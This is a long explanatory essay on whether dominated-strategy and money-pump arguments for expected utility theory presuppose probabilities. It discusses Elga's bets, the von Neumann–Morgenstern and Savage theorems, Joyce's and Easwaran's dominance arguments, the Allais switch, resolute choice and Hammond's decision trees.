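# Do dominated-strategy arguments for consistent utilities need probabilities to begin with?

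## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up the standard account, expected utility theory, as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent could choose in other ways, so the theory needs a defence. A popular one is the dominated-strategy argument that an agent whose choices fit no utility function gives up something it could have kept.

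The formula contains both utilities and probabilities, but the argument is usually about only the utilities. The source of the probabilities is less clear, because some of the theorems behind the argument concern options that already have probabilities attached, while in others an observer infers the probabilities from the agent's choices.

### Two bets

A pair of bets from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) shows how much can be established without probabilities. Let H be some event, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H happens and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if H happens and loses $10 if it does not. The agent knows from the outset that it will be offered both bets. It decides on A, then on B, and its opinion about H stays the same throughout.

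| Plan | If H | If not H |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Take A only | −10 | +15 |
| Take B only | +15 | −10 |
| Take both | +5 | +5 |

Taking both bets leaves the agent $5 better off than refusing both, whether or not it rains. An agent who prefers more money to less can therefore rank taking both above refusing both without any view about the weather. Elga claims that a perfectly rational agent takes at least one of the bets. He does not claim that the agent must take both, since someone nearly certain of rain would do better with B alone.

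The advance notice matters because neither A nor B is a sure gain by itself. Someone who hears only about A and refuses it, then refuses B when it arrives as a surprise, has not turned down a sure gain either time. The plan of refusing both loses the $5, but only an agent who knew both offers were coming could have rejected that plan.

Now bring in a probability. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to H, and suppose with Elga that the agent values every dollar equally, so that it goes by the expected gain in dollars:

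- Bet A: −10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 25p
- Bet B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

Such an agent refuses A only if p is at least 0.6 and refuses B only if p is at most 0.4, so no probability fits both refusals. This is connected to the $5 that the two refusals waste. The bets' expected gains add up to $5 whatever p is, so at least one bet must have an expected gain of $2.50 or more, and an agent that maximises expected dollars will take it.

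That is a small dominated-strategy argument. It goes from "do not throw money away whatever happens" to "choose as if you had a probability for H". But the second half assumed that dollars measure what the agent cares about, which the first half did not need. Suppose that losing $10 counts as −30 for the agent and winning $15 counts as +15. Offered either bet on its own, the agent now refuses A if p is at least 1/3 and refuses B if p is at most 2/3, so p = 0.5 explains both refusals. (If it knew that both bets were coming, it would still take the pair, since $5 for certain beats nothing.) The comparison between the first and last rows of the table still holds after this change, but the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 no longer apply.

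### The vocabulary

A *state* is a way the world might turn out, specified in every respect that matters to the decision. Elga's bets have two states, H and not-H, while a bet on the roll of a die has six. An *event* is a set of states. For example, the event "an even number" is the set of 2, 4 and 6.

An *act* is an option described by the outcome it yields in each state, with no probabilities attached. Bet A is the act "lose 10 if H, win 15 if not". *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson, 2013) defines an act mathematically as a function from states to consequences. A *lottery* is an option described by the probability it gives to each outcome, such as "win 15 with probability 0.4, otherwise lose 10". To write bet A as a lottery, somebody has to supply a probability for H.

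That probability can come from two places. A *stated chance* is part of the problem's description before the agent chooses anything, as when the problem includes a fair coin. An *implied probability* is the weight given to an event, between 0 and 1, that an observer infers from the agent's choices. If an agent that values every dollar equally takes bet A on its own merits, the observer can infer a weight of at most 0.6 on H.

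A *utility* is a number assigned to an outcome so that the agent's choices can be described as maximising a weighted sum. If an agent is indifferent between $1 million for certain and an even chance of $5 million or nothing, utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million represent that indifference. Utilities of 0, 10 and 20 represent it equally well, because only the ratios of the differences between utilities matter.

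Dominance comes in two forms, and confusing them can easily bring probabilities into an argument unnoticed. One option has *statewise dominance* over another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. Taking both bets statewise dominates refusing both. One option has *stochastic dominance* over another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher probability for some level. For example, one ticket pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails, while another pays nothing on heads and $11 on tails. Neither dominates the other statewise, because each does better in one state. If the coin is fair, the second ticket dominates stochastically, because both tickets give an even chance of at least $10 but only the second can pay $11. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the second ticket no longer dominates stochastically, even though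 the payoffs are the same.

A *dominated strategy* is a plan of choices that another available plan dominates. Dominance here means statewise dominance unless an author names another relation. In the table, "Refuse A, then refuse B" is dominated. The other three plans are *admissible*, meaning that no available plan dominates them.

The last two terms are kinds of theorem. A *representation theorem* is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one, for preferences between lotteries. The statistician Leonard Savage proved another, for preferences between acts. As the philosopher James M. Joyce describes it, Savage laid down constraints on how a person ranks the options and showed that anyone who satisfies them ranks acts by expected utility. Neither proof involves losing money.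 A *dominance theorem*, by contrast, starts from the premise that the agent avoids dominated options or sure losses. The simplest example is betting prices. An agent that pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if H, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if not H, has spent $1.15 on tickets that will together pay exactly $1. So an agent that avoids sure losses cannot offer to buy both tickets at prices that add up to more than $1.

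A good set of axioms need not guarantee that an agent avoids dominated acts. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, an April 2026 post, sketches a proof that an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between some act and another that dominates it. The proof depends on the infinitely many states that Savage's framework requires.

### The dispute

*On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 post, gives the usual argument that rational agents must maximise expected utility. According to this argument, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem proves the claim, and anyone who violates the axioms can become a "money pump", someone a trader can extract money from through a series of swaps. This conflates a representation theorem with a dominance claim. The theorem does not involve traders, so connecting it to the dominance claim requires a separate demonstration,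 for each axiom, that an agent who violates it loses something.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about advanced AI, tried to make the argument without assuming probabilities at the start. He uses "coherence theorems" to mean results showing that if your choices are not self-defeating in a particular way, they can be viewed as consistent in a corresponding way. From the standpoint of these theorems, he wrote, "we don't start with a notion of 'probability'". In his view, one should first prove that anyone who avoids dominated strategies behaves as if multiplying utilities by certain quantities, then show what those quantities must be like, and only then call them probabilities.

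Yudkowsky illustrates the middle step with someone who weights heads at 0.6 and tails at 0.7. That person will trade one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04, and will end up a fifth of an apple short however the coin lands. The example uses no stated probabilities, but it assumes that the person already multiplies utilities by weights, which the first step was supposed to establish. For that step Yudkowsky cites the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, and admits that he does not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. He instead gives a partial illustration using the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles with stated percentages. In a footnote he concedes that nothing in the essay is a proof, only a set of intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. His claim not to start with probability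 therefore depends on theorems that he names but does not work through.

John Wentworth defended Yudkowsky's essay on this point in a note beneath it, nominating it for the annual review of LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts it. He complained that most objectors know only von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, whose assumptions they rightly find too strong, and do not know about the complete class theorem or Savage's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent has preferences between lotteries, so their theorem takes probabilities as given. In what Wentworth regards as the real coherence theorems, an observer derives the probabilities from the agent's behaviour, and two agents may have different probabilities.

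The complete class theorem is an awkward example for this side, however. Wald scored a policy by its expected loss in each state, averaging over the observations that the agent might make in that state. The problem therefore includes the probabilities of those observations from the start. The theorem then derives weights on the states themselves, which were not given. It is correct to say both that the theorem assumes probabilities and that it derives them, because the two descriptions refer to different probabilities.

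*A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, also on LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about other routes to probability. Cox's theorem derives the laws of probability from conditions on degrees of plausibility, but it assumes as an axiom that a plausibility is a real number. Dutch book arguments, which go from sure losses to rules for betting prices, seem to the post's author to presuppose some form of expected utility maximisation. The post recommends Savage's approach, which derives probability and utility together from preferences between acts.

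Elliott Thornley raised a deeper objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists under his name and that of Dan H. He denied that any of the theorems people cite proves what they claim it does. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* cites his remark that Savage's theorem concerns neither dominated actions nor vulnerability to exploitation. This is correct, so Savage's theorem answers the complaint about needing stated chances but not Thornley's, because it does not start from avoiding dominance. The Dutch book theorems do start there, but they end with constraints on betting prices or degrees of belief. The complete class theorem starts there too, but it assumes an agent that already ranks the possible results consistently. None of these theorems derives expected utility maximisation from avoiding dominated strategies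 alone.

A defender can reply that no plain-English summary of a theorem lists every premise, and that the claim is fine once the missing premises are restored. That seems fair as a point about summaries. But one of the missing premises is completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Critics of the argument doubt completeness, and a summary that omits it omits part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

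### Four questions to put to any such argument

Much of this disagreement comes from people checking different things. Someone judging a particular dominated-strategy argument can check them one at a time.

1. **Does the problem come with stated chances?** Look at how the argument describes the options. If it mentions percentages or a fair coin, the options are lotteries, and the conclusion will be about how an agent uses chances that it already accepts. Elga's bets involve none.

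2. **Has somebody already measured the payoffs?** The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 depended on valuing every dollar equally. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), who study how people can justify their decisions, likewise work with a model in which the states and the utilities are given. From such a starting point one may learn something about probabilities, but one cannot claim to have derived the utilities as well.

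3. **May anyone use a randomising device?** Suppose that an agent is indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if a spinner stops in a sector covering 60% of the wheel. An observer can read off a weight of 0.6 for rain, which nobody stated. The chance on the wheel was stated, though. A device also allows a plan such as "toss a coin and take A or B accordingly", which enlarges the set of plans that might dominate the one under discussion.

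4. **Which axioms does avoiding dominance not supply?** Completeness is one candidate. Another is independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. Some axioms also look more like dominance than they are. Baccelli and Hartmann, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage introduced that principle only as an informal dominance condition, to motivate two of his formal postulates. One of the two is that a preference between two acts does not depend on the states in which they give the same outcome. An agent can violate that postulate in a choice between two acts neither of which dominates the other, so a ban on choosing dominated acts would not by itself rule the violation out.

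## When the chances are stated

When von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem in 1944, many economists doubted that utility had a magnitude. Ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices reveal only an order. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 describe the choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this example to show that if any numbers in the right order will do, the act with the highest expected utility often depends on which numbers the observer happened to pick. Von Neumann and Morgenstern responded by letting the agent choose between lotteries as well as sure things.

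### The theorem

Take lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, and write pA + (1 − p)C for the mixture that gives lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise. The theorem has four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries A, B and C:

- *Completeness*: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
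- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B. Both mixtures must give A and C some chance.
- *Independence*: for any p above 0 and below 1, the agent prefers A to B if and only if it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and is indifferent when the expected utilities are equal. For a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

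EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

If u represents the preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Because the probabilities add up to 1, replacing u with au + b turns every expected utility EU into a·EU + b, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same.

Some presentations add a fifth axiom, reduction, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries that lead to the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, even if one has further lotteries as prizes. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* defines a lottery as a probability measure on outcomes. The two are the same lottery under that definition, so the axiom is unnecessary.

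The numbers p₁, …, pₙ in the formula come straight from the description of the lottery. The only thing the theorem constructs is u.

### Measuring a utility

Suppose that an agent's favourite holiday is a week by the sea, its least favourite is a week at home, and a weekend in the city comes somewhere between. Give the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, which is only a choice of scale. Then offer the agent the city for certain or a lottery that gives the sea with some stated chance and home otherwise. At a 50% chance of the sea the agent takes the city, and at 90% it takes the lottery. If it is indifferent at 70%, then

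u(city) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The observer can use this number to predict other choices. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of the sea or home, and another gives a 60% chance of the city and home otherwise. By independence, the observer can replace the city in the second lottery with the 70% chance of the sea that the agent finds equally good. The second lottery then gives a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of the sea, compared with 50% in the first, so the agent should prefer the first. The general proof works in much the same way. Continuity helps to guarantee that, for each outcome, there is some chance of the best outcome that the agent finds equally good, and independence allows the substitutions. Every lottery can then be reduced to a chance of the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility.

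The method also works for outcomes beyond the two reference points. If the agent is indifferent between the sea for certain and a 50% chance of a cruise, with home otherwise, the cruise has a utility of 2. The method fails for someone who likes the sea best but prefers the city to any lottery with even a tiny risk of a week at home. That person violates continuity and is never indifferent between the city and such a lottery, so the method can't assign the city a utility.

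Now remove the 70%. Let the agent be indifferent between the city for certain and an act that yields the sea if it rains on Friday and home if it does not. Even if the observer assumes that the agent multiplies utilities by weights that add up to 1, all that follows is u(city) = w, where w is the weight on rain. A utility of 0.7 with a weight of 0.7 fits the choice, and so does a utility of 0.2 with a weight of 0.2. Trying a different event only adds another unknown weight. The procedure has lost its first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that they were relying on a numerical probability here. They thought that someone who rejected their reading of it could axiomatise probability and preference together, but they left that for another occasion. (Once a stated chance has fixed u(city) at 0.7, the same choice does reveal that w is 0.7, and Anscombe and Aumann later used stated chances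 in this way to measure beliefs.)

The agent must also believe the 70% printed on the ticket. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore assumes a "Probability Coordination Principle", which ties the agent's degrees of belief to the objective probabilities. If an agent distrusts the organisers and thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, its indifference means that the city is worth 0.5 to it, and an observer who writes down 0.7 has measured its utility wrongly.

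### What the theorem leaves out

Since the theorem does not mention dominated strategies, its axioms need a separate defence, as section 1 noted. A defence of independence might use a sequence of choices meant to show that an agent who violates the axiom ends up with a dominated plan. Completeness would need its own defence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it conceivable, and perhaps more realistic, that a person sometimes neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally desirable.

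The theorem also does not explain why an agent should weigh uncertain outcomes by their probabilities. The definition of a lottery already contains part of the answer. On a roulette wheel with as many red pockets as black, "$10 on red" and "$10 on black" are the same lottery, so the framework cannot express the preference of a person who would much rather bet on red. The theorem does not apply when nobody knows the chances.

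People sometimes defend the weighting by arguing that, over enough independent gambles, total winnings are very likely to come close to total expected winnings. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, gives two reasons to doubt this defence. A good series of choices can contain bad individual ones, and no finite series makes the result certain, so the agent still needs a principle for comparing uncertain totals. Choosing whichever series will probably turn out better would be a bad principle. Consider a gamble that wins 1 unit of utility with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 units otherwise. Ten rounds leave the agent ahead about 90% of the time, but the expected total is a loss of about 90 units. A principle that gives proper weight to rare large losses looks very much like expected utility itself.

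### Chances that do not come from choices

A stated chance can still describe something other than someone's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two such readings of the probabilities in expected utility: objective chances, which it attributes to von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. A well-made roulette wheel has a physical chance of stopping on red whatever anybody wants, but it is less obvious that a given result in next year's election has one.

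Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probability to be long-run frequency. *Expected utility theory from the frequentist perspective* (Hu 2013) builds this reading into the theorem. The agent's preferences are between infinite sequences of outcomes, and each outcome's limiting frequency in the sequence replaces its probability. Each axiom is an exact translation of one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and the result is an average of utilities weighted by frequencies. The premises no longer mention probability, but the frequencies are still given in the problem's description, just as the 70% was. An agent that faces a choice only once still needs a reason to care about the frequencies in an endless sequence.

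Cox's theorem starts from belief instead. As section 1 noted, it assumes that degrees of plausibility are real numbers. It also assumes that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibilities of A and of B given A. If F is the rule for "and", then F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z), because "A and B and C" means the same however it is bracketed. With some further technical assumptions, a change of scale turns F into ordinary multiplication, and the rescaled plausibilities obey the laws of probability. For example, someone who rates rain at 0.36 and no rain at 0.16 may be reporting the squares of 0.6 and 0.4.

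Easwaran calls these assumptions quite strong and notes that critics may see them as begging the question, since they contain a counterpart to each of the probability axioms. Cox's theorem is also limited to belief, so it does not explain why an agent deciding whether to hold a picnic should multiply the utility of a dry day by 0.4 rather than by 0.16.

Joyce's accuracy argument of 1998 gets to probabilities from dominance, but the dominance is between sets of beliefs, and what counts as better is being closer to the truth. Take the weights of 0.6 on heads and 0.7 on tails from Yudkowsky's example, and treat them as degrees of belief. Score inaccuracy by squared distance, where the truth is 1 for the side that lands and 0 for the other:

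| Degrees of belief | Inaccuracy if heads | Inaccuracy if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 heads, 0.7 tails | 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65 | 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45 |
| 0.45 heads, 0.55 tails | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is more accurate however the coin lands. Joyce proved that this generalises if the measure of closeness to the truth meets certain conditions. For any degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey those laws and are closer to the truth in every state. The agent does not need to bet or to want anything except accuracy.

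However, the argument depends on the conditions placed on the measure. With plain distance instead of squared distance, both pairs score 1.1 if heads and 0.9 if tails, so neither improves on the other. Like Cox's theorem, the argument also covers only belief. Easwaran points out that it doesn't connect the agent's probabilities to its actions.

### Building up from dominance

Easwaran aims to supply that connection. He starts with an agent that already has probabilities, perhaps for Joyce's reasons, and already values outcomes, and he works out which preferences between acts it ought to have. This reverses the orthodox view, on which preferences come first and an observer constructs probabilities and utilities from them. He begins with a dominance principle and adds two principles of indifference. If the agent ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then it ought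 to prefer A to C, so each new indifference extends dominance to more pairs of acts.

Under *Dominance*, the agent should prefer A to B if A gives a better outcome in every state. This condition is stricter than the statewise dominance of section 1, which also covers acts that tie in some states.

Under the swapping principle, the agent should be indifferent between two acts if one can match up their states, preserving probabilities, so that both acts give the same outcome in matching states. Suppose one ticket pays $10 on heads and $1 on tails, while another pays $2 on heads and $11 on tails. Neither is better in both states. If the coin is fair, the second ticket is as good as one that pays $11 on heads and $2 on tails, which pays more than the first ticket however the coin lands. Given a rich enough supply of states, dominance and swapping together yield a strict form of stochastic dominance.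 Easwaran proves this for acts whose possible outcomes each have a positive probability, and conjectures it for the rest.

These two principles don't determine how to rank an even chance of 3 units of utility or nothing against 1 unit for certain. Any expected utility maximiser would prefer the gamble, because its expected utility is 1.5 units.

Under *Trade-offs*, the agent should be indifferent to a change that makes an act better by some amount in one set of states and worse by the same amount in another, equally probable set. Moving 1.5 units from the winning side of the coin flip to the losing side leaves 1.5 units in both states, which beats 1 unit by dominance. Unequal probabilities take more steps. An act that gains 2 units with probability 0.6 and loses 2 otherwise splits into five equally likely blocks worth 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2. Transfers between blocks can level all five at 0.4,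 the act's expected utility.

Adding the trade-off principle lets Easwaran recover the standard theory. He assumes that probabilities and utilities are real numbers and that any event with positive probability contains a less probable one that still has positive probability. It follows that, for any two acts on the same states whose utilities stay within finite limits, the agent ought to prefer the one with the higher expected utility. He also proves that the three principles never contradict one another if the probabilities are countably additive (they add up correctly over infinitely many separate events).

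The principles even settle some cases that expected utility does not. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units if that takes n tosses, so the expected utility is infinite. Adding a separate coin flip that wins 3 units or loses 1 leaves the expected utility infinite, but the agent ought to prefer the game with the extra flip, because moving 1.5 units from the win to the loss turns the flip into a gain either way. But the principles do not rank the Pasadena game, whose expected utility is undefined, against any fixed amount.

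The strict form of dominance can contradict trade-offs. Suppose an infinitely thin dart lands somewhere on a line, and one act yields 2 units if the dart hits the exact midpoint and nothing otherwise. Trade-offs make this act exactly as good as one that always yields nothing, but strict dominance requires the agent to prefer it because it is better in one state and never worse. Easwaran avoids the contradiction by not requiring this preference. Savage's axioms also permit this kind of indifference (section 1).

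The construction is a dominated-strategy argument that reaches expected utility, but its premises include both probabilities and differences in value between outcomes. It needs the differences because a trade-off makes sense only if 1.5 units is the same amount on heads as on tails. The orthodox theory derives those differences from preferences between lotteries. Easwaran leaves open what else could determine them, and allows that the question may eventually lead back to a representation theorem. In the abstract of *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, he grants that his assumptions are about as strong as the classical ones. He does not initially assume that the agent can rank every pair of acts, or even every pair of outcomes, but the result that recovers expected utility gives each outcome a real number, which does rank the outcomes.

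A critic of expected utility will object to the trade-off principle. A risk-averse agent may care more about raising the worst outcome than about raising the best one by the same amount, and so may not treat the two changes as cancelling out. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that allows for such an agent, and Easwaran reports that the axiom separating her theory from the classical one corresponds to his trade-off principle. He suspects that a modified version would suit her theory equally well. If so, someone who accepts the probabilities, the utilities and dominance can still reject expected utility.

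## Replacing stated chances with events

People often defend the independence axiom with a story in which an agent that violates it pays money for nothing. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* tells such a story about a switch, based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. The story includes stated chances, but its argument doesn't need them.

### The Allais switch

Allais's puzzle concerns two choices, given here with Yudkowsky's numbers. Each gamble pays nothing if the agent does not win.

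| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | 100% |
| 1B | $5 million | 90% |
| 2A | $1 million | 50% |
| 2B | $5 million | 45% |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A, but no utility function fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring 1A means that u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), while preferring 2B means that 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Dividing the second inequality by 0.5 gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. An expected utility maximiser must choose 1B and 2B if the extra $4 million is worth more than one-ninth as much to it as the first million, and 1A and 2A if it is worth less.

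The preferences also violate independence, because 2A is a 50% chance of playing 1A, and 2B is a 50% chance of playing 1B.

Yudkowsky turns this into a loss. A switch is set to A, and in one minute someone will toss a fair coin. On heads the agent gets nothing. On tails it plays 1A if the switch is at A, or 1B if the switch is at B. Before the toss the agent is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails, so the agent is now choosing between 1A and 1B, and it pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

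| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at A | 0 | $1,000,000.00 |
| Pay to move it to B, then pay to move it back on tails | −$0.01 | $999,999.98 |

The round trip leaves the agent one cent worse off on heads and two cents worse off on tails, so it is statewise dominated by leaving the switch alone. That would be true even if the coin landed heads 99 times in 100. The 90% doesn't matter either, because the agent never plays 1B.

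The agent's reason for paying depends on the chances. Someone who prefers 2B to 2A with a fair coin might not want to move the switch if tails were almost certain, because the choice would then be nearly the same as the one between 1A and 1B. A version of the argument without chances therefore has to start from different preferences.

### The same loss without numbers

We can replace the fair coin with a bent one that nobody has tested, and the 90% chance with a draw from an urn that contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. On tails, A pays $1 million, and B pays $5 million if the ball is red. The game has two versions, which differ only in what the agent gets on heads.

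| Act | Heads | Tails, red ball | Tails, black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with nothing on heads | 0 | $1m | $1m |
| B, with nothing on heads | 0 | $5m | 0 |
| A, with $1m on heads | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B, with $1m on heads | $1m | $5m | 0 |

Suppose the agent prefers B when heads pays nothing but prefers A when heads pays $1 million, perhaps because A then guarantees a million. This violates the sure-thing principle, the axiom that a preference between two acts does not depend on states where they have the same outcome. A and B pay the same on heads in each version, so the heads payoff should not affect the choice between them.

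A trader can exploit the violation. In each version the trader sets the switch to the option the agent likes less, and the agent pays a penny to move it. If the coin lands tails, the agent faces the same choice in both versions, between $1 million for certain and $5 million if the ball is red. If the agent now prefers the certain million, it pays again to move the switch back in the version where heads pays nothing. If it prefers to bet on red, it pays again to move the switch back in the other version. (If it is indifferent, the trader can charge two cents for the first move and pay the agent one cent to reverse it.) So in one of the two versions the agent is worse off in every state than if it had never touched the switch.

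The coin and the urn have no assigned probabilities in this game. The argument derives the sure-thing principle, which is about acts, from avoiding dominated plans. It does not establish independence, which is about lotteries and cannot be stated in this game because it needs probabilities.

*On The Independence Axiom* defends the preferences that the trader exploits. It argues that an agent faces the whole package at once, so what it would get on heads can reasonably affect the risks it takes on tails. Its two examples point in opposite directions. A large safety net on heads is supposed to make risks on tails more acceptable, but in Allais's puzzle, a million in the shared part of the gamble is supposed to make the agent more cautious, because it would be giving up a certainty. Either pattern violates the sure-thing principle.

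### Is the loss only statistical?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Wentworth objected that the switch is only "statistical arbitrage", the finance term for a trading strategy that makes money only if the trader's probabilities are correct, whereas true arbitrage makes money whatever happens. Wentworth argued that the loss depends on the stated probabilities being correct, and that someone might believe throwing the switch changes them.

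This is wrong about the pennies. The agent loses whether the coin lands heads or tails, so no estimate of its bias makes the round trip profitable.

But Wentworth's remark about changing the probabilities raises a more serious problem. Suppose the agent thinks throwing the switch raises the chance of tails from 50% to 60%. The round trip then costs at most two cents and adds ten percentage points to its chance of a million dollars. The agent should take that deal, even though the table shows a loss on both heads and tails. Comparing plans state by state makes sense only if the choice of plan does not affect which state occurs. The argument needs this assumption, which is not a numerical probability. The trader could make it very plausible by tossing the coin and drawing the ball in advance, then keeping both covered.

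Wentworth's objection also applies in part to the argument for independence. Suppose an observer has asked the agent only about the four gambles in Allais's puzzle. To predict that the agent will pay twice, the observer must assume that the agent believes the coin is fair and that the toss has no bearing on the 90% gamble. If the agent suspects that the trader rigs the gamble whenever the coin lands tails, it no longer faces the choice between 1A and 1B that the observer asked about. So deriving a loss from a violation of independence does require the observer and the agent to agree on the chances. The urn version avoids this by starting with preferences between acts.

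### What the argument needs instead

The trader relies on two facts about how the agent chooses. After tails, the agent acts on the preference it has then, which depends only on what can still happen. And when the agent pays the first penny, it doesn't consider that it will later pay to undo the move.

It's hard to blame the agent for this failure if the second offer comes as a surprise, as with Elga's bets. If the agent knows about both offers in advance, one can fairly accuse it of choosing a dominated plan, but then it also knows enough to avoid the loss.

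The argument also assumes that the dollar amounts describe the outcomes fully. Someone might find getting nothing much worse after giving up a guaranteed million than in a game that never guaranteed anything. For this person, the two zeros under "Tails, black ball" are different outcomes, so the preferences need not violate the sure-thing principle. Yudkowsky allows that people can value a feeling of certainty, but doubts that a minute of it is worth giving up a chance at $5 million if they would otherwise want that chance. Also, if observers may redescribe the outcomes by adding a new feeling whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no choice could violate the principle.

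### Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

An agent can look ahead by working backwards from its last choice, which decision theorists call *sophisticated* choice. In the version where heads gives the agent nothing, suppose it realises that after tails it would pay to return the switch to A. It would then gain nothing by first paying to move the switch to B, so it leaves the switch at A and keeps its pennies.

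But the trader can also offer the agent a $100 lock that keeps the switch at B. Beforehand, the agent prefers B by much more than $100, and it knows that without the lock it will move the switch back to A. So it buys the lock. In every state, it is $100 worse off than if it had moved the switch to B for a penny and left it there.

Whether the agent chose a dominated plan depends on what counts as an available plan. It could have left the switch at B without a lock, but it knew that it wouldn't. *On The Independence Axiom* calls sophisticated agents immune to money pumps, but grants that their plans may be dominated from their initial standpoint. In *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022) identify a condition on an agent's preferences between acts that holds exactly when every plan it would carry out is also optimal from that standpoint.

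In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen suggested an alternative called *resolute* choice. The agent compares whole plans before the toss, picks the best and sticks to it. It pays one penny to move the switch to B, and after tails it refuses to pay another. It needs no lock. Leaving the switch alone does not dominate this plan, because the agent wins $5 million under the plan if the ball is red. This agent violates the sure-thing principle without incurring the loss.

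The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that resolute choice can require an agent to act against its preferences at the moment of choice. After tails, the agent would rather have the certain million, and only its earlier plan stops it from choosing that. A defender can reply that people keep promises they would rather break and stick to diets for similar reasons. The economist Mark Machina avoids the objection by letting the later preference depend on risks the agent has already run. His agent still prefers B after tails because it considers what could have happened on heads. But then two people facing the same urn and prizes may choose differently only because one of them would have won a million if a coin had landed the other way.

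Such agents also can't simplify decisions by ignoring the states in which their options give the same outcome. Briggs made this criticism of Buchak's theory. Buchak replies that it doesn't show her risk-averse agents to be irrational, but acknowledges that it brings out some drawbacks of her theory.

*On The Independence Axiom* gives a practical example of resolute choice, an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of their wealth. This investor evaluates bets by the logarithm of wealth when gains compound and by dollars when gains add up. The post treats this change as a violation of independence, but it need not be one. Someone who always maximises the expected logarithm of their final wealth has a single utility function and satisfies independence, however the bets work. They also stick to their plans, so sticking to a plan does not by itself show that someone violates the axiom.

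### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond defends independence and the sure-thing principle by looking at how an agent behaves across all possible decision trees. A decision tree is a branching diagram of the choices an agent will face and the things it will learn along the way. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, uses three kinds of branching point:

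| Branching point | What the tree specifies | What Hammond derives from it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision node | The agent's options | A complete and transitive ranking |
| Chance node | A positive probability for each branch | Independence |
| Event node | The states that lead to each branch, with no probabilities | The sure-thing principle |

Trees for the last two results also contain a decision node, so that the agent has something to choose.

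Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, summarises Hammond's 1988 paper of the same name. An AI model wrote the summary, and Hammond called it very good. Two of Hammond's premises matter most here. *Consequentialism* means that if the same outcomes are achievable in two decision trees, the agent's behaviour must lead to the same outcomes in both. *Consistency* means that the agent treats the rest of the tree as it would treat a new problem, regardless of how it got there.

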